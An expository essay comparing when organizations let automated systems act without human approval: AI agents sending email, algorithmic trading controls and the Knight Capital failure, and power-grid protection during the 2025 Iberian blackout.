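# Why organizations let machines act alone in some domains and not in others

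## What is puzzling about where machines may act alone?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. An organization that automates a task must decide how much of it the machine may do alone, and whether a person must approve an action first. Engineers have studied that choice since at least the 1970s, in settings such as remote-controlled vehicles and aircraft. Organizations now face it again with general agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that plan and act through many tools across many kinds of task. Most older automated systems are special-purpose, each built for one task with a fixed list of possible actions.

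Organizations' choices about where machines may act alone look odd when compared. Suppose a fund decides to buy a million dollars' worth of shares. Software splits the purchase into hundreds of small orders and sends them to exchanges without anyone approving any of them. If a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay, a device that measures the current on the line, detects the fault and opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second. It does this without an operator's permission, even though some streets may go dark. But if an office worker tells a general agent to write to a supplier and move a meeting to Thursday, the agent writes the message and waits for the worker to approve it. The French AI company Mistral builds its agent, Work, this way. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* gives sending an email as its first example of an action that needs the user's approval.

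A misplaced meeting seems to matter less than a million dollars or a blackout, so one might expect organizations to require approval for trading and grid control rather than for scheduling. This contrast may be partly an illusion, and the next three sections test it by examining trading, power grids and messages. One reason to doubt it is that OpenAI's rule for Operator, its early web-browsing agent, required confirmation for significant actions and gave both "submitting an order or sending an email" as examples, as the news site Futurism reported. An order on a shopping site differs greatly from an order on a stock exchange, but the pairing suggests that the kind of machine matters as well as the kind of action.

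### Authority, ability and the value at stake

Authority to act alone is permission for a system to carry out an action without a person approving it first. It applies to a particular action, so the same program can be allowed to search a mailbox but not to send email from it. An employer, a regulator or the user has to grant this authority.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. On this definition, developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a mediocre one can have a lot if its tasks are simple. Autonomy in this sense describes how a system works, while authority describes what it has permission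 to do. The two usually match, and a mismatch, such as an agent sending a message it was supposed to hold back, is a breach.

The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency grows with the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs unwatched in the background all day with only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy. If another agent has a browser and a dozen other tools but keeps asking for feedback, it has high agency and low autonomy. A protective relay closely resembles the calculator agent. The puzzle is that machines with little agency often have the most autonomy.

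When an organization decides who approves what, the loss an error would cause is a more useful measure than the amount of money involved, though the two are easy to confuse. If software executes a million-dollar order badly, the fund doesn't normally lose the whole million. Paying 0.05% too much, for example, loses it $500. A bad email can lose a customer even though it moves no money.

### Levels and stages of automation

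The usual vocabulary for degrees of automation goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank were interested in machines that work by themselves for short stretches under a person's supervision. An arm of that period could unscrew a nut, testing after each turn whether it still resisted, and return control to the operator once the nut came free.

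Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prints a later version in its design standard for human factors, in the chapter *Automation* (2003). From the bottom up, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The system offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out an action if a person approves.
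6. It gives a person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for that.
10. It acts with no human involvement.

Authority to act alone begins at level 6, where the machine may proceed if no one objects. The agent with the email to the supplier is at level 5, where a person still decides whether it acts. A relay at level 7, only two levels higher, opens a breaker and informs the person in charge afterwards.

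For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the same FAA standard advises designers to stop at suggesting an action, which is level 4. A neighbouring item assigns tasks that need flexibility in an unpredictable environment to the person. Uncertainty may explain why relays act alone while emails wait for permission, since risk alone would suggest the reverse. Instruments can recognize a short circuit, dangerous as it is, but a machine would find it much harder to tell whether a supplier will take offence at a curt message, even though much less danger is involved.

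Giving a whole system a single level of automation also hides differences between the stages of its work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split that work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. An email assistant may collect and summarize the earlier correspondence by itself, propose one reply, and leave the sending to a person. The share purchase is nearly the opposite, because people chose what to buy and how much, and the software then works out the timing and sends the orders. The relay handles all four stages by itself. So a machine can be said to act alone in a trade even though a person made the most important decision.

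In a small experiment reported in *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source general agent. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. In another, which the researchers classed as higher in stakes, it identified which file was the final version of an assignment and checked that nothing was missing. Students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.65 for the email but only 2.40 for the assignment check. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without a confirmation step.

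High stakes alone did not lead participants to demand approval. But the comparison is loose. The assignment check ended in advice that the student could verify before submitting anything, whereas the email task continued through the final stage and reached another person. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways at once and that their design cannot isolate which difference explains the result. The participants were also students using a test account, so the result reflects personal preference, and a company might base its policy on other considerations.

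Levels and stages of automation are better for describing a system than for predicting how people will work with it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the human-factors researcher David Kaber that models based on them may fail to describe how operators of complex systems behave.

For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* replaces the ten levels with five roles for the user. It illustrates them with one agent that is asked for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The agent's capability stays the same at every level, and only the user's role changes. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page on demand. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the plan, divides the work with the agent, and can take over any part. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives directions and comments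 but leaves the planning and the work to the agent. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or has reached a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who has a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

Real products don't fit neatly into one of these levels. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, from a research project at MIT, finds features of levels 2, 3 and 4 in one OpenAI product. Users could take over, the agent could ask for feedback, and in some cases it went ahead if none came, but it still needed the user's input for certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart. This is a good reason to ask about authority separately for each action. (OpenAI has since replaced the product with ChatGPT Work, according to the help page *ChatGPT agent*.)

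### A rule for acting or asking

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz used decision theory to determine when a machine should ask the user before acting, with email as his test case. His program LookOut, built at Microsoft Research, read each message a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

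Call that probability p. Acting is better than doing nothing by an amount B when the user wants the service, and worse by an amount H when the user doesn't. The expected gain from acting is then pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive when p is greater than H / (B + H). If an unwanted interruption does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when p exceeds 75%. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because interruptions then do more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more from inaction.

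A machine can also ask before acting. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action and less useful than a wanted one, so it tends to be the best choice when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to want the action. There are therefore two probability thresholds, one between staying quiet and asking and another between asking and acting. Horvitz points out that designers or users can set these thresholds directly rather than calculate them, and that their choice implies a view of the benefits and drawbacks. A company does this when it requires a click before every email is sent.

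A simplified version of the test suits organizations better. Assume that someone has already requested the task, so that doing nothing is off the table and the remaining worry is error. Let p_m be the machine's error rate, p_r the error rate that remains after a person's review, L the loss per error, and c the cost of asking, meaning the reviewer's time plus whatever the delay costs. Acting alone has an expected cost of p_m × L. Asking first has an expected cost of p_r × L + c. The machine should therefore act alone when

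**(p_m − p_r) × L < c**

The left side is what a review saves on average, and the right side is what it costs. Here is the rule applied to two actions, with invented numbers:

| | Email | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate, p_m | 2% | 0.1% |
| Error rate after review, p_r | 0.5% | 0% |
| Loss per error, L | $400 | $500 |
| Cost of asking, c | $2 | $5 |
| Average saving from review | $6.00 | $0.50 |
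| Better choice | Ask a person | Act alone |

An error in the trade costs more than an error in the email, yet the machine makes the trade without approval. The machine makes fewer mistakes on trades, and reviewing them costs more because prices move while the reviewer reads. Reviewing the trade would save money only if the loss per error exceeded $5,000. The email is closer to the point where review breaks even, and would reach it if the machine's error rate fell from 2% to 1%.

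Under the rule, review has value only for the mistakes the reviewer catches. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the problem of users who lose interest and approve whatever appears. Review then leaves the error rate unchanged (p_r = p_m), so the saving is zero and each request for approval takes time without preventing mistakes.

Most of the proposed explanations for the uneven pattern amount to claims about one term of the rule:

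- Reversibility, how far and at what price people can undo an action, changes L. If a correction costs $10, a mistake costs about $10.
- Observability also changes L, because people or software that see a system going wrong can stop it before the damage grows.
- Reputational harm, the loss that comes from how others react, adds to L beyond the direct damage.
- Verifiability, whether someone can judge a result cheaply, soon and without dispute, affects how well anyone knows p_m. It takes roughly 3,000 checked actions without a single error to be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.1%. Where checking is slow or people disagree about what counts as an error, p_m remains a guess, and a cautious organization will guess high.
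- Speed changes c. For a relay, the delay while an operator reads a message could cost the equipment.

The rule has a serious gap because it weighs each action separately and uses only averages, which hide errors that occur together. Suppose the trading software in the table sends a million orders a day. If its errors are scattered, a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 bad orders and a loss of $500,000 each day, which the firm can treat as a running cost. But software that works perfectly for 999 days and gets every order wrong on the next has the same average error rate, and it loses $500 million in one day. The rule treats the two cases the same, although the firm is likely to survive only the first. Something similar happened in 2012 to the American broker Knight Capital, whose faulty software sent out unwanted orders for about 45 minutes.

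Approving each order individually would be an expensive way to guard against a day like that. A loss limit would be cheaper. It is enforced from outside the system and stops the system once it has lost or changed a set amount. A $1 million limit would stop the imaginary firm's system after 2,000 bad orders.

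## What may a trading system do without asking a person?

Once a fund has decided to buy a million dollars' worth of shares, software can make every remaining choice without approval. At some firms, software also makes the original decision. EU rules therefore distinguish investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which determine how to carry out a decision that a person or software has already made. The distinction comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which contains the detailed rules on algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets.

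### One order from signal to execution

Suppose the fund wants to buy 20,000 shares that trade at about $50 each. A portfolio manager has chosen the company and the amount, perhaps after a program flagged the shares as cheap. Ordering all 20,000 at once would push up the price, so the manager hands the purchase to an execution algorithm with a maximum price and an end-of-day deadline.

One well-known execution algorithm spaces out its small orders with the aim of paying the day's average price, weighted by trading volume. If a tenth of the day's trading in these shares normally happens in the first half-hour, the software tries to buy about 2,000 shares in that time. It chooses the size, price and timing of each order, and a router picks the exchange. If no seller accepts an order, the software cancels it and tries a different price or another exchange. It subtracts each purchase an exchange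 reports from the number left to buy, and stops once it has bought 20,000 shares.

People give most approvals before the system starts trading. Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm uses it, and again before any substantial update. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades and exchanges it uses, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on its positions.

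At some firms, a trader may have to authorise single orders or batches before they go out, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). EU law still counts this as algorithmic trading if a program has set the order's price, timing or any other parameter except its destination. Figures for algorithmic trading therefore overstate how much trading goes ahead without approval.

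ESMA describes professional trading without algorithms as now an exception. In India, algorithms account for more than half of the volume in the National Stock Exchange's cash market and about 40% at its rival BSE, after a fourfold rise in a decade, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump*. For US shares, WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts high-frequency trading alone, which is too fast for a person to approve each order, at just over half of volume.

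### Limits the software cannot change

In the United States, the main control is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 for brokers with access to an exchange. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

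The American broker Matrix Executions (2022) describes one such threshold. It adds up the value of a client's orders and positions for the day, and once the total reaches the client's limit, it rejects every order that would increase the total. The total resets overnight. This is a type of loss limit, although it caps the amount a client commits rather than the amount lost.

RTS 6 requires similar checks on price, size and value, and adds a cap on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that disables the system after a strategy has repeated a set number of times. A designated member of staff then has to switch it back on. While the system runs, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem.

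Under European rules, if a firm wants to send an order that its own controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify the trade and a designated individual must authorise it. Orders within the limits don't need a person to approve them individually.

A kill switch cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. ESMA advises that a single decision by the firm should be enough to trigger it. It does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that uses it late still owns whatever its software has bought. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second, have mechanisms to manage volatility, and be able to suspend a member's access (copy at Better Regulation).

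The best-known mechanism for managing volatility is the circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move too far too quickly. US regulators strengthened theirs after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when about $1 trillion of market value disappeared in less than half an hour. The crash began when a mutual fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion. As Beunza and Millo (2015) explain in *Blended Automation*, the algorithm treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency firms were trading the contracts rapidly, so the algorithm sold faster, and prices fell further. The market recovered after the futures exchange stopped all trading for five seconds.

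A person had decided on the sale, and the program controlled only its pace. That control was enough to turn a large but ordinary sale into a crash, so how a trade is executed is not always a minor detail.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its router received large "parent" orders and divided them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traced the failure to Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

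Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the router and did not retest Power Peg. The old code stayed on the servers but could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to launch a programme for retail investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old activation flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

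At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff messages that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally did not read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. For each of the 212 parent orders it processed, Power Peg kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares had already been traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass that information to the router. In 45 minutes, the 212 orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second.

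Senior staff could see that something was wrong because a large position was building up in an account where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automated control enforced it, and the unwanted positions grew by an average of more than $2 million every second. Knight's risk monitor had no link to order entry, so it could not block orders. It also sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

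Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians searched for the fault while the router continued to trade. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still contained Power Peg, so new orders activated it and made the problem worse.

By the end Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and now had to buy. Knight asked for the trades to be cancelled, but the exchanges cancelled only those in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. After unwinding the rest, Knight had lost more than $460 million. Within a year it had merged with a competitor, GETCO. It also paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

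An enforced loss limit could have stopped the router early on. Knight already had one in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a set level. But the SEC found that when Knight assessed its controls under the new rule, it did not consider that the router itself might malfunction. Perhaps Knight saw the router as mere infrastructure, since it never decided what to buy.

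Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### How trading firms manage the risk

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) examines how other firms handle such dangers, using 189 interviews with people at 141 institutions. Most of the interviews were at firms that specialize in algorithmic trading. Standard practices included testing a strategy on past market data, starting it with small amounts and increasing them gradually, and keeping a kill switch ready.

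Min and Borch looked most closely at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades its own money. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables connecting the firm to its trading system in Illinois. The system kept trading normally because it ran on a server next to the exchange's computers, but staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed. They switched to a slower monitoring tool, judged it inadequate, and pressed the kill switch. Trading firms routinely use it when losses get out of control, but Tyler had not lost anything.

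Even so, the firm took almost 30 minutes to act, and Knight's whole disaster lasted 45 minutes. Min and Borch conclude that careful staff are not enough at these speeds and need automated controls as a backup. Tyler is also close to a best case. It agreed to be named in the research and hoped to set an example for the industry, and Min and Borch believe it has gone further than most firms.

Safeguards that protect one firm can also hurt the market. During the Flash Crash, the NYSE's public price data for several stocks ran more than 20 seconds late on average. Many firms' programs detected that these prices didn't match their faster private data and stopped trading as a precaution. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed buyers from a falling market. US regulators thought these pauses did not play a dominant role in the crash, while later researchers considered the data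 problem critical.

### Why the New York Stock Exchange kept people

The NYSE has a safeguard that hands trading to people instead of stopping it, as a kill switch would. Beunza and Millo studied how this came about. Specialists, dealers each responsible for particular stocks, used to run auctions on the trading floor that could take up to 30 seconds. New regulation then required the exchange to answer orders within a second. Rivals in London and Paris had replaced their floors with software, but the NYSE wanted to keep its floor.

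The exchange first tried running human auctions and automatic matching at the same time, but this failed. By the time a specialist had found a match for an order, software had often filled it elsewhere. From 2008, the exchange let software handle ordinary trading and reserved people for the opening, the close and unusually volatile periods. If a stock's price moved past a set threshold, trading in it switched automatically to a manual auction.

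This happened about 50 times on a normal day and more than 70,000 times on the day of the Flash Crash. Floor traders saw that no economic news explained the collapse and concluded that prices on other exchanges were not real. Procter & Gamble fell to $39 elsewhere but only to $56 at the NYSE. Other exchanges later cancelled about 15,000 trades as clearly erroneous, while the NYSE floor cancelled none.

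The comparison comes from a letter by the NYSE's own lawyer, though Beunza and Millo found that the official report on the crash supported it. They also note that the NYSE's fully electronic sister exchange did have to cancel trades, which suggests that people made the difference. But according to Min and Borch, trading halts at the NYSE did nothing to relieve distress in the wider market, and orders that moved from the NYSE to Nasdaq overwhelmed its systems.

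At the NYSE, software made ordinary trades without human approval. People took over when conditions no longer resembled those the software was built for. Beunza and Millo doubt that the arrangement can last without changes, because floor traders who trade by hand for only a few minutes a day may not be able to train their successors.

### Small decisions and large ones

In the share purchase, a person makes one large decision and software makes hundreds of small ones under a cap. If the manager picks the wrong company and its shares fall by 30%, the fund loses $300,000. If the software pays five cents too much per share on an order for 100 shares, the fund loses $5. Trading firms commonly keep the allocation of money for people and delegate choices where a single mistake loses little, which seems to explain why they are comfortable with so much automation.

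But some firms automate allocation too. ESMA's list of what trading algorithms do includes deciding to rebalance a portfolio. Since 2014 Tyler Capital has relied entirely on a machine-learning system that devises its own trading strategies from data. European law allows this. RTS 6 does not reserve investment decisions for people, and its testing requirements do not apply to algorithms that only choose investments, provided that people carry out the resulting orders by hand.

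Tyler is an imperfect test because it mostly trades at high frequency, where results quickly show whether a strategy works. It isn't evidence that a pension fund would let software move a fifth of the fund's assets into one country's shares for a decade.

Even at Tyler, though, people set the limits. The firm once hired lawyers to help it simulate a catastrophic failure, and its engineers had to relax some of the controls to make the trading system fail badly enough. So a more reliable distinction is whether a decision falls within a set limit, in which case firms will often delegate it, or changes the limit, in which case they keep it. A program that picks its own investments with $10 million of the firm's cash, and cannot borrow or sell short, can lose at most $10 million, while Knight's router, which never picked an investment, lost 46 times as much.

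## What may automatic grid controls do without asking a person?

According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds on 28 April 2025. Knight's staff, by comparison, had 45 minutes to find their fault. During the collapse, automatic devices disconnected power stations, customers and finally the lines to France without human approval.

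Grid companies normally let certain devices act without asking a person, each by a rule that engineers set in advance. They do this because a short circuit or a sudden shortage can quickly spread to other regions. The wires store almost no energy, so power stations must supply as much as customers use at every moment. If they supply too little, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America.

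### From milliseconds to minutes

Protective relays are the fastest of these devices. A distance relay, a common type on long-distance lines, measures voltage and current and divides the voltage by the current. The result, called impedance, shows roughly how far away a short circuit is. On a line with an impedance of 30 ohms from end to end, the relay might measure more than 200 ohms in normal use, but 15 during a short circuit halfway along. If engineers have set the relay to act below 24 ohms, it opens the circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. For faults further away, it waits a little longer so that a relay closer to the fault can act first and fewer customers lose power.

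Other relays protect equipment from high voltage. On Spain's 400-kilovolt (kV) grid, most of these relays at wind and solar plants disconnect the plant if voltage stays at 444 kV, about 11% above normal, for around a second, according to slides by the US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025). At 20% above normal, they disconnect it after about 0.2 seconds.

Automatic load shedding responds to a shortage of generation, usually detected from the grid's frequency alone. When the frequency falls below a threshold, relays at substations disconnect a block of customers, and if it keeps falling they disconnect another. In continental Europe, the mandatory steps start by disconnecting about 5% of demand at 49 hertz and reach a total of about half by 48 hertz. Each step takes a fraction of a second. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires such a scheme in every national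 grid's defence plan, the set of emergency measures meant to prevent a collapse.

In simulations by ENTSO-E, the association of companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, the defence plan worked well for imbalances of up to 5% of total load, provided the grid did not split into separate parts. Rooftop solar panels have made load shedding less predictable. A district with many panels may produce much of its own power at noon, so disconnecting it saves less power than planned and can even make the shortage worse.

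Automatic generation control works more slowly and does much less drastic things. Every few seconds, it calculates how far one area of the grid is from where it should be:

**Area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + K × (actual frequency − normal frequency)**

K is how many megawatts (MW) the area is expected to respond by when the frequency changes by one hertz. Suppose K is 5,000 and a power station in a neighbouring area fails, which lowers the frequency by 0.02 hertz. Local controls at power stations everywhere respond within seconds, and as a result the first area exports 100 MW more than scheduled. Its error is 100 − (5,000 × 0.02) = 0, so it makes no further correction and leaves the neighbour to replace the lost power.

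If an 800 MW station fails inside the area instead, local controls make up 100 MW and exports fall 700 MW short. The error is −700 − 100 = −800. The software signals other power stations in the area to produce 800 MW more within several minutes. It can change their output only within a range set aside for this purpose. A person could make a correction like this by hand, so a lack of time can't be the only reason for automating it.

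### What operators still decide

People keep most of the decisions that involve planning. They choose which lines to take out of service for maintenance and which power stations to keep ready. They may also redispatch the grid by ordering power stations to depart from the electricity market's schedule. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) lists switching lines and changing transformer settings as manual voltage controls, while power stations and some electronic equipment respond to voltage automatically.

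Restoring a grid after a blackout is also largely up to people. In Spain it took until about 4 a.m. the next day. Operators tried to restart several regions from power stations inside them, but some attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. The failures were hard to foresee, and operators had to change their plans as they went.

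Software also plays a large part in slower decisions. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's electric load, uses a program that recalculates every five minutes how much each power station should produce. Most pricing anomalies in ERCOT's real-time market came from wrong data fed into that program, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), and some could go unnoticed for more than six months. A fixed rule can therefore give wrong results for a long time if nobody checks its inputs.

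### Machine learning on the same grid

Grid operators give much less authority to machine-learning software, which derives its behaviour from data, than to controls that follow rules written by engineers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grids of the United States and Canada, said in a November 2024 white paper that the operator should have the final input on actions generated by AI.

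ERCOT's plans of August 2025 are consistent with that. It used machine learning to forecast how much energy batteries would hold and how much power large flexible customers would use, and it was developing a tool to find the pricing anomalies. Most of the further uses it lists for itself are forecasting, detecting unusual data and speeding up calculations. It also sees a role for large language models in the control room, where they would process measurements, flag problems and recommend emergency actions, including load shedding.

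A simple frequency relay may cut off a district without approval, while a language model is only allowed to recommend doing so. The harm to customers is the same in both cases, which suggests that grid operators care a lot about how a machine decides. But a relay acts when the grid is seconds from collapse, while an operator considering a recommendation would probably have minutes.

ERCOT's reasons for caution about language models are that they were trained on little specialist data, lack safety guardrails, are not adapted to the physics of the grid and produce probabilistic outputs. It also attributes the slow adoption of machine learning in general partly to the difficulty of seeing how a model produces its output. Experts who rely on their own knowledge of the grid hesitate to trust such a model when reliability is crucial.

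European operators have described similar uses. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* comes from a French-led working group of an international association of power engineers. The group surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. It then studied five applications in depth: forecasting renewable generation, assessing the grid's security, handling alarms, inspecting equipment from images and managing congestion. It describes such tools as support for the people in control rooms. The group also cites finance as a warning, since the World Economic Forum had raised concerns that widespread AI was reducing the role of human judgment there.

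The survey is old by the standards of AI, but more recent projects still use AI mostly to advise or plan. In July, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In October, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) named maintenance planning and demand forecasting as applications, and reported that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back wider use. In December, *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) described ERCOT's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on planning new connections to the grid.

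All of this is consistent with NERC's position. Engineers have proposed going further, and ERCOT's survey lists frequency and voltage control as possible uses of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. But if any large transmission operator already lets learned software open breakers or set voltages by itself, it has not made this widely known. Learned software can still affect the grid indirectly, because an operator who trusts a bad forecast from it may keep the wrong power stations running.

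### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal cut power to more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. The panel found a combination of causes and did not assign liability.

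Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators, lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise voltage, while equipment that absorbs it lowers voltage. One example is the shunt reactor, a large coil that operators connect to the grid when voltage is too high.

Power and voltage on the grid oscillated from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Spanish and French operators stopped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing Spain's exports to France, but this also left lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because voltage had dropped too low during parts of the oscillations.

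At 12:32, voltage began to rise quickly. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules at the time had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they now absorbed less of it just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Then the disconnections began:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of overvoltage, and the grid loses 355 MW of wind and solar generation. |
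| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, load shedding starts, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect, and the link to Morocco is also lost. |

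Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines near it more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage further, so relays disconnected more plants. The lines to France disconnected only 24 seconds after the transformer did, and a direct-current link to France lasted three seconds longer.

Many protection settings did not match the requirements or did not suit the grid. Some relays had thresholds below the required limits, and some disconnected plants instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. Others measured voltage away from the point where the plant connected to the grid, as Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) explains.

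When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below the normal European limit of 420 kV. Near Badajoz, the last readings were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, just below Spain's limit of 435 kV. A relay with the typical 444 kV threshold would not have tripped at those voltages, although they were rising so fast that the last readings may be too low.

Better settings might not have been enough. Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kV in some conditions and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Even a relay that followed the rules could disconnect a plant soon after the grid passed its permitted maximum. A relay that disconnects a plant early protects that plant's equipment but leaves the other plants with a higher voltage. Trading firms whose programs stopped during the Flash Crash created a similar problem.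 Relays also helped spread the North American blackout of 2003.

Load shedding then worked as designed in both countries. The scheme detected the falling frequency and disconnected customers, which would normally help to restore the balance between generation and demand. But those customers had also been absorbing reactive power and loading the lines, so disconnecting them tended to raise the voltage further, as *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains. The scheme's rule did not include voltage because its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation. By the time frequency fell, the plants were disconnecting because of high voltage, and cutting demand could not stop them.

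Absorbing more reactive power could have helped. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, which meant noticing the voltage rise, choosing which reactors to use and switching them on. They had less than a minute before the Granada transformer disconnected. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but not that the unused reactors alone would have been enough.

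Manual control carried risks of its own, besides being slow. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. It warns that so many actions can leave operators with a poorer picture of the grid, and that fast switching can change the grid before operators' software has checked for danger, since it often runs only every five or ten minutes. In recorded calls, operators discussed a shortage of power stations able to control voltage in the south and cited the market's order of costs as an obstacle to starting more. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review. Both are Spanish utilities that own power stations, so they had an interest in attention falling on the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica insists that it did not fail and that the panel found no breach by the company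 that could have caused the blackout.

Automatic action also limited the damage. Relays on the lines to France detected that the two grids had fallen out of step and separated them. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe had no disturbance. The failure is therefore evidence both for and against letting relays act alone, since relay settings at power plants had helped to spread it across Spain.

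### More automation after the blackout

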